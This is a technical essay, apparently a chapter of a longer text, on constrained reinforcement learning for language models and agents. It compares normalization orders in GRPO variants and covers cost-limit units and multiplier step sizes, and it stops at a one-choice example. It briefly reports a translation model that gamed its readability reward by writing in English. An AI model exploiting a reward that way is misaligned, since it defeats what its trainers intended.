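*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) compares combining the signals before standardization ("scalarized rewards") with combining them after ("scalarized advantages"). Its algorithm, Constrained GRPO, standardizes the signals before combining them and learns the multipliers. Each cost is 1 if an attempt breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, and a softmax makes the multipliers λ_k and a separate reward weight λ_R add up to 1.

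### How the shared denominator changes the weights

Write Z_R for the standardized reward and Z_k for the k-th standardized cost. Since R − mean(R) = σ_R Z_R, and likewise for each cost, combining first gives

A = (λ_Rσ_R/σ_S) Z_R − Σ_k (λ_kσ_k/σ_S) Z_k.

This is Girgis and colleagues' theorem on effective multipliers. The weight on each standardized cost is λ_kσ_k/σ_S instead of λ_k. With a single cost,

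σ_S² = λ_R²σ_R² + λ²σ_C² − 2λ_Rλ Cov(R, C),

so the weight also depends on whether attempts that earn more tend to cost more.

If a group has σ_R = 10, σ_C = 0.1, no correlation, and a weight of 1 on both signals, then σ_S = √(100 + 0.01), or about 10. The standardized reward then has a weight of about 1 and the standardized cost a weight of about 0.01. To give them equal influence, λ would have to be 100.

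The second part of the argument concerns what happens when a multiplier changes. Let g be the policy gradient from one group, and let N_k be the group's average of centered cost times the gradient of the attempt's log-probability. For multipliers without the softmax, the derivative is

∂g/∂λ_k = −N_k/σ_S + [Cov(S, C_k)/σ_S²] g.

The first term is the intended effect, a stronger push against cost k. The second arises because λ_k also appears in σ_S, the denominator shared by every signal. Girgis and colleagues call this shared-denominator coupling.

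Consider the case where σ_R = σ_C = 1, λ_R = 1 and the signals are uncorrelated. If the code combines the signals before standardizing, a multiplier λ of 1 gives each standardized signal a weight of 0.71. Raising λ to 3 increases the cost weight by only a third, to 0.95, and cuts the reward weight by more than half, to 0.32. If the code standardizes first, the same change raises the cost weight from 1 to 3 and leaves the reward weight at 1.

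### Which order preserves the multiplier

The ratio of the two weights is 3 either way. The coupling term is a multiple of g itself, so it changes the length of the group's gradient but not its direction. Within a single group, the reward and a second constraint have weights in the ratio λ_Rσ_R to λ₂σ₂, which doesn't contain λ₁. Girgis and colleagues write that changing one multiplier also alters the relative weighting of the reward and the other constraints, but this isn't literally true within a group.

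In fact, combining first is the order that preserves the original Lagrangian's direction within a group. It divides R − λC by one number, so the raw-unit penalty weight w is still λ. Standardizing first gives

w = λσ_R/σ_C,

the same formula as for PPO code that standardizes both advantages with the help of a critic. In the group with deviations of 10 and 0.1, a multiplier of 1 gives w = 1 if the code combines first and w = 100 if it standardizes first.

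Whether to standardize before or after combining the signals depends on the units intended for the multiplier. If λ = 1 means that one unit of cost is worth one point of reward, a typical cost difference of 0.1 should matter little compared with a typical reward difference of 10, and the weight of 0.01 is appropriate. If it means that typical differences in cost and reward should matter equally, the signals must be standardized before they are combined. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not exactly preserve the original unnormalized Lagrangian objective, and claim only that it gives a more stable signal in normalized units.

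*AP-GRPO* (2026), a method for reconstructing impaired speech, standardizes a reward and a constraint signal separately and presents the result as an approximation of the Lagrangian's gradient direction. In general, that holds only if the two standard deviations are equal or if the multiplier is redefined in standardized units for each group.

### Groups in which only one signal varies

The case against combining signals before standardization is much stronger when a batch contains many groups. Each group has its own σ_S, so the batch gradient is a sum of group gradients with different divisors. *Plan-R1* (2025), a paper on trajectory planning for driving, points out that GRPO in effect weights each group by 1/σ, which can distort the priorities the designer set through reward scales.

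The distortion is largest when all attempts in a group have the same cost. The combined score then varies only through λ_R R, and standardizing it gives

λ_R(R − mean(R))/(λ_Rσ_R) = Z_R.

The reward weight λ_R cancels, so this group's reward signal keeps its full strength even if a constrained algorithm has lowered λ_R to 0.05 because violations are far too common.

Suppose a batch has ten groups and cost varies in only one of them. All nonzero standard deviations are 1, reward and cost are uncorrelated, λ_R = 0.05 and λ = 0.95. Over the ten groups, the original Lagrangian and standardizing first both give reward a total weight of 0.5 and cost a total weight of 0.95. Combining first gives reward a weight of 1 in each of the nine groups without cost differences and 0.05 in the tenth, for a total of 9.05, while cost gets a total of 1.00. No multiplier can raise the cost total above 1 in this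 example. Combining first therefore preserves the Lagrangian direction in each group but not in the batch.

The same cancellation can make a tiny penalty dominate. If every attempt in a group gets the same reward, the combined score varies only through λC, so standardization gives cost a weight of 1 whether λ is 0.01 or 100. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a version of this in agents that receive a small bonus on top of their main reward. When all attempts at a task fail, standardization cancels the bonus's coefficient, so the bonus can determine most of the advantage.

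### One violator in a group of eight

Standardizing cost by itself has a different weakness, which appears when violations are rare. With a cost of 0 or 1 and k violators among G attempts, *TRiMS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more briefly, gives the standard deviation as √(k(G − k))/G. The standardized cost of a violator is therefore √((G − k)/k). For a group of eight:

| Violators | σ_C | Violator's standardized cost | Each other attempt's |
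|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | none |

A lone violator scores 2.65, while four violators score 1 each. The squared scores add up to 8 in every group with any variation, so one violation produces as strong a total signal as four. Part of the lone violator's higher score comes from centering, since it is further from the group's mean. Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies a raw difference by 3.0 when there is one violator and by 2.0 when there are four, which makes a lone violation count about 1.5 times as much as it would if there were four.

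A group gives no cost signal when none of its attempts violate the constraint, which is reasonable. It also gives none when all eight do, even though the policy most needs correction from that starting point. Combining reward and cost before standardization doesn't help, because centering removes any cost that all attempts share.

If 1% of attempts violate a rule independently, 92% of groups of eight contain no violation and 7.5% contain exactly one. Most cost gradients then come from a single violation in a group, with a standardized score of 2.65. For a binary cost in a group of eight, the smallest nonzero σ_C is 0.33, which limits how much dividing by σ_C can magnify the cost signal, while a PPO batch has no such limit.

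Costs on a continuous scale lack this protection, so standardization can magnify chance differences in a learned harm score, just as it magnifies a cost critic's errors. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of agents whose reasoning degrades during training, shows that dividing by the standard deviation gives the gradient's squared error a lower bound proportional to 1/variance. If the standard deviation is ten times smaller, the minimum squared error is a hundred times larger, other things being equal.

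*TRiMS* keeps the group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. This helps when a few groups have rare events and the rest of the batch is more varied, but it would make things worse for costs that are rare everywhere. At a violation rate of 1%, the batch's standard deviation is about 0.1, so a lone violator in a group would score 8.8 instead of 2.65. The batch's standard deviation exceeds that group's 0.33 only when the batch's violation rate is above 12.5%. The floor suggested earlier for PPO's cost divisor would be safer here too.

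### Earlier methods that standardize each reward

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proposed standardizing each reward separately in *MO-GRPO*, for problems with several rewards and no learned multipliers. They proved that in very large groups with uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between one reward and GRPO's usual advantage is that reward's standard deviation divided by that of the summed reward. For standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, the correlations are about 1 and 0.01, as before. Standardizing each of K rewards before summing them makes every correlation 1/√K, or 0.71 for two rewards.

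In one test, a policy chose among 50 options, each with a hidden quality. Three rewards measured that quality with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1, and part of the first was subtracted from the second. Ordinary GRPO improved the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO improved all three. This test favors separate standardization because the largest standard deviation came from noise. When a reward varies widely because some attempts are much better than others, dividing by its standard deviation gives less weight to useful information.

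In an experiment closer to practice, Ichihara and colleagues rewarded English-to-Japanese translations for accuracy and readability. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the trained model avoided difficult Japanese words by writing in English. MO-GRPO reached 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy. Another language model judged the translations against the original model's, and preferred MO-GRPO's 68.8% of the time and GRPO's 35.6% of the time.

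*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) standardizes each reward within the group, sums the results, and then also standardizes the sum over the whole batch. The last step keeps the advantages from growing with the number of rewards, without changing the balance between rewards.

The main argument given for GDPO, which standardizes each reward before combining them, is that combining first discards information. With two binary rewards and two attempts, combining first gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. (These values use the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1.) GDPO gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case, where one attempt beats the other on both rewards. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captions, extends the argument to attempts with equal totals but different mixtures of rewards. Combining first gives these attempts the same advantage,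 while standardizing first usually gives them different ones.

For a constrained problem, this second kind of lost information is not clearly a defect. At λ = 1, an attempt with a reward of 2 and a cost of 1 has the same Lagrangian score as one with a reward of 1 and no cost. An algorithm that follows the Lagrangian should treat them alike and let the multiplier update change λ if costs are too high. The comparison of totals is a better argument, since GRPO gives a small improvement and a large one the same advantage.

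Liu and colleagues tested the method on tool calling, where a model has to call the right functions in a fixed format. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of responses in the correct format was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the gains from GDPO were smaller, at 1.7 percentage points in accuracy and 0.6 in correct format.

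They also tried centering the combined reward without dividing it. This would preserve the Lagrangian's direction across a whole batch, because no group has its own divisor. Accuracy was 29.3%, but no response had the correct format. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so with equal weights the format reward probably had too little influence. A learned multiplier could have raised its weight, but the weights in this experiment were fixed.

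Separate standardization doesn't guarantee that fixed weights work as intended either. On math problems, Liu and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for correct answers and for staying within 4,000 tokens. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers were too long, with either GRPO or GDPO. The model kept meeting the length limit, which was easier than answering correctly. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With GDPO, accuracy on the AIME competition problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

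### Tests with learned multipliers

Girgis and colleagues compared combining signals before and after standardization on three kinds of task. The smallest was a 10-by-10 grid in which an agent had to reach a goal within 80 steps. Lava covered 20% of the tiles, and the agent's battery lost 5% of its charge per step unless it stopped to recharge. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1. Stepping on lava and letting the battery fall below 10% each had a cost, with a limit of 0.01. Each of the 8,000 updates used eight groups of eight episodes, and the experiment used five random seeds.

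When the code combined the signals before standardizing them, both violation rates dropped to nearly zero early on and stayed there, even though the learned multipliers were small. When it standardized them first, the rates rose towards their limits, learning varied less between seeds, and the final policy was better. Staying below the limits is safe, so standardizing first improved performance rather than safety. The agent used the violations it was allowed in order to reach more goals.

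A further experiment hints at the cause. Girgis and colleagues fixed the weight on lava at different values from 0 to 1. When the code combined the signals before standardizing them, even a weight of 0.01 almost eliminated lava steps, while standardizing first gave gradual control. They attribute such effects to group variances and covariances, which alter the effective weights. In the extreme case, which probably matters a lot here, the weight cancels out. If all eight attempts reach the goal, or all eight fail, their rewards are equal, and combining first gives any positive weight on lava the same effect.

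The second task was NAVSIM-v2, a benchmark built from recorded driving. A 3-billion-parameter vision-language model planned four seconds of driving at a time. The reward included progress and comfort. Three constraints required the car to avoid at-fault collisions, stay in the drivable area and follow the driving direction, each in 99% of cases. GRPO sampled 16 trajectories per scene. The combined driving score multiplies pass-or-fail safety terms by an average of the other measures, so a single serious violation makes it zero. Stage 1 uses 450 ordinary observations. Stage 2 uses 5,462 synthetic ones that start from poor positions or headings that the planner has to correct.

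| Method | Score, stage 1 | Score, stage 2 | In drivable area, stage 1 | Progress, stage 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 | 0.789 | 0.836 |
| Constrained GRPO, combining first | 0.743 | 0.436 | 0.887 | 0.868 |
| Constrained GRPO, standardizing first | 0.774 | 0.516 | 0.928 | 0.796 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.737 | 0.536 | 0.891 | 0.721 |

Standardizing the signals before combining them was better in both stages. The difference of 0.031 in stage 1 could be due to chance, since the sampling error of each score over 450 observations can be as large as 0.02. The difference of 0.080 in stage 2 is much too large to be sampling error alone, though variation between training runs could account for some of it. PPO-Lagrangian scored highest in stage 2 and avoided more collisions in both stages, but it made slower progress and needed a second 3-billion-parameter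 model as its critic. No method in the table kept the car in the drivable area 99% of the time.

The multipliers during training also fit the cancellation explanation. When the signals were combined first, the multiplier for the drivable area rose almost to its maximum of 1 and the reward weight fell almost to zero. Yet the car still left the drivable area too often, and its progress score kept rising. In every scene where all 16 trajectories had the same safety record, the reward weight would have canceled, so lowering it would not have weakened the incentive to make progress. When the signals were standardized first, drivable-area compliance improved within about 1,000 steps, and progress fell along with the reward weight.

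Fixed weights gave worse results than learned multipliers, whether the signals were combined or standardized first. With equal weights, the stage 1 scores were 0.445 for combining first and 0.490 for standardizing first. With weights tuned to the initial model's weaknesses, they were 0.463 and 0.623, respectively. All four scores are below that of the model before reinforcement learning.

The third task was GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The reward favored short answers, and the constraints covered correctness, formatting and whether the answer was an integer. The correctness limits were 75%, 90% and 95% for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, respectively. GDPO served as a comparison without constraints. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with average length in tokens in parentheses.

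| Method | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 60.4% (347) | 64.2% (753) | 89.1% (328) |
| GDPO | 62.9% (297) | 77.0% (330) | 76.8% (127) |
| Constrained GRPO, combining first | 64.0% (247) | 75.1% (335) | 73.1% (120) |
| Constrained GRPO, standardizing first | 71.2% (293) | 80.2% (350) | 88.7% (257) |

PPO-Lagrangian did slightly better than Constrained GRPO on correctness for the largest model, and its answers were 28% longer. It did clearly worse for the two smaller models. The comparison with GDPO provides little evidence about standardization, because both methods standardize the signals before combining them and only one has a correctness target.

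The two orders differed in correctness by 7.2 points for the smallest model, 5.1 for the middle one and 15.6 for the largest. Cancellation would explain why the gap was widest for the largest model. A strong model often solves a problem on every attempt, so only length varies within the group. Combining first then pushes for shorter answers at full strength, regardless of the weight on length, and the resulting model did write the shortest answers of all. Girgis and colleagues report that the policies met their limits on the training problems and that performance shifted slightly on the test problems. "Slightly" fits a drop from 95% to 88.7% better than a drop from 95% to 73.1%.

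### Later results and a third denominator

Other researchers soon adopted separate standardization for constrained training. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses it for robot-control models that learn inside a simulated world, citing Constrained GRPO as its inspiration. In *GPAgentBench-2K*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Constrained GRPO to a simulated general practitioner that questions patients, orders tests and decides whether to refer them to a specialist. They capped the safety multiplier at 6 to keep training stable. The 7-billion-parameter model missed 89.6% of necessary referrals before training, 83.6% after GRPO and 82.1% after Constrained GRPO.

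The last difference is 3 of 201 patients. Constrained GRPO also made fewer unnecessary referrals than GRPO (26.1% against 28.5%) and more correct diagnoses (52.2% against 48.5%). But the safety gain is very small for a method designed to enforce safety. One reason may be that in too many groups, every response violated the constraint. If a policy misses 89.6% of necessary referrals, at least 42% of groups of eight for patients who need a referral would contain none, and these groups give no signal that referring is better.

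Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control*, combine reward and cost before standardization, then add a second cost term afterwards. Their task is to manage a hybrid vehicle's battery over 3,605 steps so that it ends near a target charge. The algorithm subtracts multiplier penalties from the reward and standardizes the result across attempts at each time step, using a divisor with a minimum that grows with the average size of the returns. It then subtracts another penalty for missing the target, whose weight rises whenever too few attempts succeed. Because this penalty is subtracted after the division, standardization cannot cancel its weight. The method averaged 75.4% sustained feasibility, against 27.4% for PPO-Lagrangian, and removing either penalty worsened its results.

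Evidence against separate standardization comes mainly from tasks in which one reward should dominate. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training language models, lists four attempts with GDPO and its variants. None beat a baseline that gave auxiliary rewards only when the answer was correct. The collection's explanation is that normalizing every reward diluted the signal for correctness. These are brief notes on failed runs, one of which ran out of memory, so they are reason for caution but not a controlled comparison.

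*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise that keeps the combined, centered score and changes only its divisor. In ordinary GRPO, σ_S² is the sum of all variances and covariances among the weighted rewards. CorrGRPO replaces each of these with the corresponding correlation, so a reward with a large scale no longer dominates the divisor. Within each group, the gradient keeps the same direction as under GRPO, but the balance between groups can change.

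On programming tasks with seven rewards, CorrGRPO had the highest average success rate at all four model sizes. With the 7-billion-parameter model, CorrGRPO reached 51.5%, compared with 48.9% for GDPO and 47.3% for GRPO. For the three smaller models, GDPO and GRPO were within 0.2 points of each other, so separate standardization alone brought almost no benefit there.

CorrGRPO would also prevent the cancellation. If only one signal varies in a group, the sum of correlations is 1, so the method divides by 1 and that signal keeps its weight. This would be useful in constrained training, but Hu and colleagues tested the method only with fixed weights, and a learned multiplier would expose a serious problem. When attempts that earn more reward also incur more cost, the correlation between reward and negative cost is close to −1, and the sum of correlations is close to zero. If only one of eight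 attempts reaches the goal, and only that attempt crosses lava, the divisor is the tiny constant that prevents division by zero. At λ = 0.5, the attempt's centered score is 0.44, and dividing it by that constant produces an enormous advantage in favor of crossing lava. A constrained version would need a floor on the divisor because it would have to handle such conflicts between reward and cost.

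## Measuring the violation in matching units

Standardization changes the cost used in the policy update. The multiplier update uses the constraint violation instead, which many programs measure in different units. PPO-Lagrangian usually computes the violation from undiscounted episode totals, while its policy update uses advantages from a cost critic that discounts future costs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines that critic with the same discount factor γ as the reward critic.

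### Discounted and undiscounted totals

Suppose a robot incurs a constant cost c on each of T steps. The undiscounted total is cT. The discounted total from the first step is

c(1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)) = c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and a constant cost c per step, a 1,000-step episode has an undiscounted cost of 1,000c and a discounted cost of 100c, a tenfold difference. A robot with 60 evenly spaced hazard steps in that episode, each with a cost of 1, has an undiscounted cost of 60 and a discounted cost of 6.

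The difference doesn't affect the limit if the multiplier update compares 60 with 25, but it makes λ an exchange rate between discounted reward and discounted cost. Discounting shrinks an action's effects on reward and cost equally when they come equally soon. But if an action earns reward now and causes a hazard step 200 steps later, discounting reduces that cost to 13%. Deterring the action would then take a λ about 7.5 times larger than without discounting, which would be far too large for hazards directly ahead.

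A more serious error is to compare the critic's discounted prediction with the undiscounted limit. The critic's prediction of 6 for the robot is then 19 below the limit instead of 35 above it, so λ falls. The algorithm would allow about 250 hazard steps per episode, the same effect as dividing all costs by ten without changing the limit.

Off-policy algorithms, which learn from stored experience, are especially prone to this mistake. Much of that experience comes from older policies, so its average cost doesn't measure the current policy's cost. The cost critic does estimate that cost, which makes it a convenient source for the violation. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) describes a multiplier loss that uses the critic this way, λ(d − Q_C), where Q_C is the critic's discounted prediction. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps, γ is 0.99, and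 the limits on three navigation tasks are 5, 8 and 25. The formulas are consistent because they define the limit on discounted cost. However, anyone who reads 25 as hazard steps per episode would be off by a factor of ten, unless the code converts the limit. The paper doesn't mention such a conversion.

*Improving Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Method* (2021) sets the limit on the cumulative cost of an episode, then updates the multiplier with the "discounted sum (or average sum)" of earlier costs. This leaves the unit of the violation unspecified, and the same limit can't suit both a discounted sum and an average.

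### Converting the limit

A robot with a constant cost rate meets an episode limit of d exactly when its cost per step is d/T. Substituting this rate into the discounted total gives the converted limit,

d(1 − γ^T)/((1 − γ)T).

For γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, a limit of 25 becomes about 2.5. The robot with 60 hazard steps now exceeds its limit by 3.5. Since the violation is ten times smaller, η must be ten times larger to keep λ moving at the same speed. The a²/ρ rule would give a factor of a hundred, but the conversion leaves the cost in the policy update unchanged, so the factor is only ten.

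FSRL uses this formula in its version of CVPO, an off-policy algorithm from *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The user supplies the episode limit and the maximum episode length, and the code compares the converted limit with the cost critic's predictions. It logs the converted limit and the predictions, so an episode limit of 25 appears as 2.5.

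*Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) derives the same formula from a limit on how often dangerous actions may occur. It then drops γ^T, which leaves the frequency divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000-step episodes, a limit of 10% of steps becomes 0.1/0.01 = 10. Dropping the term barely changes this result because 0.99^1000 is about 0.00004. With γ = 0.999, the shortcut would convert a limit of 25 hazard steps per 1,000 to a discounted limit of 25, while the full formula gives 15.8. In a 30-step episode with γ = 0.99, the full formula lowers the limit by 13% from its undiscounted value.

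The derivation in *Feasible Actor-Critic* explicitly assumes that costs occur uniformly over the episode, but costs from real hazards are often uneven. A robot that spends exactly 25 steps of an episode in a hazard exactly meets the original limit, whenever those steps occur. If they are the first 25 steps, the discounted total is 22.2, almost nine times the converted limit. If they are the last 25, the discounted total is 0.001.

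Those totals start from the first step, but FSRL's CVPO averages the critic's predictions over states from stored experience, which removes most of the error. Averaged over all 1,000 states of an episode, a hazard step adds about 0.1 to the predicted cost as long as a few hundred steps come before it. The robot with 25 late hazard steps therefore gets the correct average of 2.5. Early costs still count for too little because few states precede them, so the robot with 25 early hazard steps gets only 0.3.

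Measuring the violation from recent episodes avoids the conversion, even if the policy learns off-policy. FSRL calls its SAC-Lagrangian an off-policy algorithm with an on-policy Lagrangian for this reason. The SAC-Lagrangian baseline in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* also compares measured episode cost with a limit of 25, while its cost critic predicts discounted costs between 0 and 100. Relying on the critic is also risky because the policy seeks actions with low predicted cost. Without a floor at zero, the baseline's predictions fell to about −800, and a multiplier update based on them would have removed the penalty.

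The drawback of measured cost is noise. The same baseline updates the multiplier using a single episode on the running tasks and a window of ten episodes on the Goal tasks.

### Violations without cost units

A measured violation, discounted or not, still depends on the unit of cost. Dividing by the episode length gives cost per step, which makes tasks of different lengths easier to compare. The robot with 60 hazard steps exceeds its limit by 0.035 per step. But if the cost is energy, the result still depends on the unit of energy. When the policy controls how long an episode lasts, a limit on cost per step is also a different constraint from a limit on cost per episode, because extra safe steps lower the average without removing any harm.

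Dividing the violation by the limit removes the unit:

(aJ_C − ad)/(ad) = J_C/d − 1.

The cost scale a cancels in the relative violation J_C/d − 1, so 60 hazard steps against a limit of 25 give 1.4 whether each step counts as 1 or 0.001. But the penalty in the policy update still contains a, so w changes by η(a/ρ)(J_C/d − 1) per update. Either dividing the cost itself by d in both updates or standardizing the cost advantages removes this factor of a.

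Relative violations work poorly under strict limits. An excess of 35 hazard steps is 1.4 times a limit of 25, 35 times a limit of 1 and 350 times a limit of 0.1. At a limit of zero, the ratio is undefined. Random variation between batches also has a larger effect under strict limits. If the limit is 0.01 hazard steps per episode and a batch has 30 episodes, the relative violation is −1 when the batch has no hazard steps and 2.33 when it has one, so the multiplier jumps whenever one of these rare steps occurs.

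Dividing the violation by a negative limit reverses its sign. The later rounds of *Safe RLHF* used a limit of −3 on a learned harm score. An average score of −1 exceeds that limit by 2, but 2/(−3) is about −0.67, which would lower the multiplier when it should rise. Dividing by the absolute value of the limit fixes the sign, but the result is still undefined when the limit is zero.

Dividing the excess by a fixed reference budget, such as the largest budget that Kwon and colleagues use, works at any limit. With a reference of 25, an excess of 35 gives 1.4 whether the limit is 25, 1 or 0. The cost scale still cancels, as long as the reference is in the same units as the cost. This suits their agents, which receive different budgets in different deployments and start each one with λ = 0. Dividing by the actual budget would make λ change much more for the same excess when the budget is small.

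Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, avoid arbitrary units by using indicator costs, an approach that Constrained GRPO also takes. An indicator cost is 1 when the agent shows a certain behavior and 0 otherwise. Its expected discounted sum is

J_C = Z × (frequency of the behavior),

where Z is the sum of the discount weights γ^t and the frequency weights each step in the same way. Dividing J_C and its limit by Z leaves a limit between 0 and 1, which a designer can choose directly. For example, an agent may have to look at a marker 90% of the time and stay out of lava 99% of the time. For the marker, the cost is 1 whenever the agent looks away, and the limit is 0.1.

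In practice, Roy and colleagues average the cost over all steps in a batch, without discounting, and compare the resulting frequency with the limit. They still train the critics with a discount factor below 1, for numerical stability. The critics therefore estimate a different quantity from the one compared with the limit, but the limit and the measured frequency are in the same units.

Indicator costs also make limits easier to choose. Roy and colleagues point out that for some earlier experiments, researchers first had to train an unconstrained agent to learn what costs were typical. But an indicator ignores severity. If a light touch and a serious collision both count as 1, the agent has no reason to prefer the touch. A designer can give each type of contact its own indicator and limit, but the problem then has several constraints.

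### Several constraints with one dual step size

Setting fixed penalties by hand quickly becomes impractical as constraints are added. Roy and colleagues tried seven penalty sizes per constraint on a navigation task, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. Many of the seven worked when the marker constraint was the only one. When they added the lava constraint, 2 of 49 combinations gave a policy that met both limits and performed well. When they added a third constraint, on running out of energy, none of the 343 combinations gave a policy that met all three limits and performed well.

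Learning the multipliers replaces this search with one update per constraint, often with the same step size η for all of them. Suppose a delivery robot collides on 10% of its trips and uses 100 units of energy per trip, with limits of 5% and 50 units. The violations are 0.05 and 50. With η = 0.01, the collision multiplier rises by 0.0005 and the energy multiplier by 0.5, so the update adds 1,000 times as much weight to energy as to collisions.

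The policy update then multiplies each cost by its own multiplier. The excess energy subtracts 0.5 × 50 = 25 points from the objective, while the excess collisions subtract 0.0005 × 0.05 = 0.000025. The excesses differ by a factor of 1,000, but the penalties differ by a factor of a million, because the size of each cost affects its penalty both directly and through the multiplier. The robot would learn to save energy long before it learned to avoid collisions, although nothing in the task makes energy more important.

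No shared step size can correct this. Suppose the right exchange rates are 1 point per percentage point of collisions, which is a multiplier of 100 in these units, and 0.1 points per unit of energy. After one update, the energy multiplier is five times too large, while the collision multiplier would need 200,000 updates at a constant violation to reach 100. To reach both values in 50 updates, η would have to be 40 for collisions and 0.00004 for energy.

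If the designer divides each cost and its limit by that limit, both violations become 1. The required multipliers become 100 × 0.05 = 5 and 0.1 × 50 = 5, and with η = 0.1 both multipliers reach 5 in 50 updates. The required multipliers are equal only because of the exchange rates in this example, but they will usually be much closer than in the original units.

Dividing only the violations is not enough. Both multipliers would then rise by 0.1 per update, but the collision multiplier would still need to reach 100, which takes 1,000 updates, while the energy multiplier would need to reach only 0.1, which takes one. Adam has the same problem when it updates the multipliers directly.

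FSRL gives each cost its own controller but uses the same gains for all of them. With the default gains, the first update sets the energy multiplier to about 7.5 and the collision multiplier to 0.0075. The code then divides the whole objective by 1 plus the sum of the multipliers, so the weights become 0.12 on reward, 0.88 on energy and 0.0009 on collisions. Standardizing the cost advantages wouldn't help, because the multipliers would still differ by a factor of a thousand. If the user enters a single limit, FSRL applies it to every cost, which makes sense only if the costs share a unit. Users with costs in different units should rescale them before passing them to the algorithm and give each its own limit.

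Indicator costs reduce the difference in scale between violations but don't remove it. An untrained agent might look away from the marker on 90% of steps and stand in lava on 5%. Against limits of 10% and 1%, the violations are 0.8 and 0.04, so the first multiplier initially grows 20 times as fast as the second. Dividing each violation by its limit gives 8 and 4, which reduces the ratio to 2. Roy and colleagues apply a softmax to their multipliers, which bounds the weights but doesn't equalize the violations.

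### Measured cost with an imagined policy update

The two updates can also take their costs from different sources. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, October 2026) describes CA-MAMBA, which trains teams of agents mostly inside a learned simulator. The simulator predicts rewards and costs over 14 imagined steps, and a critic estimates what follows. The policy update standardizes the resulting reward and cost advantages separately, so λ = 1 gives them equal weight. The multiplier update uses the undiscounted cost of real episodes. Shmueli and Shperberg acknowledge that even with a perfect simulator, these two updates would not follow the gradients of a single objective.

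They use real costs because imagined costs are too low. In 17 of 18 runs, the simulator predicted less cost than the agents incurred over the same 14-step window. On a HalfCheetah running task with a limit of 25, the shortfall under the learned multiplier was 35%. If the same shortfall applied to whole episodes, a multiplier based on imagined cost could settle at a real cost of 25/0.65, or about 38. With measured cost, the multiplier can settle only where the real cost meets the limit.

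If the simulator underestimates every cost by the same proportion, say a third, standardization removes the error from the policy update once the critic has adjusted. It doesn't remove errors that differ between states.

Shmueli and Shperberg compared several multiplier rules on a StarCraft battle between two teams of eight marines. The cost is the number of allied units lost, and its limit is zero. If enemies remain at the end, surviving allies usually count as lost too. The table shows averages over three runs after 100,000 steps.

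| Multiplier rule | Final λ | Cost | Battles won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 0 | 5.28 | 63% |
| Updated from imagined cost | 0.22 | 2.49 | 95% |
| Updated from measured cost | 0.54 | 2.05 | 95% |
| Fixed at 1 | 1 | 1.75 | 97% |
| Fixed at 5 | 5 | 8.00 | 0% |
| Three-term controller, measured cost | 8.28 | 8.00 | 0% |

Measured cost clearly produced a larger multiplier than imagined cost. The difference in losses is less certain, since the losses behind each average have a standard deviation of more than 0.4 between runs.

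The learned multiplier λ rose slowly partly because of the scale on which cost was measured. It was updated four times per episode with a step size of 0.00001, so even losing all eight units in a battle raised it by only 0.00032. λ would need 3,125 such battles to reach 1, but 100,000 steps contain only about 3,000. On HalfCheetah, where the cost counts steps above a speed limit, agents without a penalty ended one set of runs at a cost of 474. With a cost limit of 25, the same update schedule would raise λ by 0.018 per episode, 56 times as much. Dividing the StarCraft cost by the team's eight units and the HalfCheetah cost by its 1,000 steps would reduce that difference to about a factor of 2.

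A multiplier can react too quickly or too slowly. The three-term controller, with gains chosen for the running tasks, multiplied the current violation by 1, so a cost of 8 immediately added 8 to λ. The agents learned to avoid combat, and nearly every battle timed out at the full cost of 8, so the violation stayed at its maximum and kept the penalty high. On HalfCheetah, the learned multiplier was too slow for a limit of 5 and missed it by a factor of 3.6. A step size ten times larger met that limit with 25% less reward, while a fixed λ of 1 met it with about the same reward as the slow multiplier.

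### When the multiplier has nothing to multiply

Shmueli and Shperberg also construct a problem in which the measured violation is correct and the multiplier still grows forever. An agent makes one choice between two actions, with a cost limit of zero:

| Action | Reward | Real cost | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 1 | 1 | 0 |

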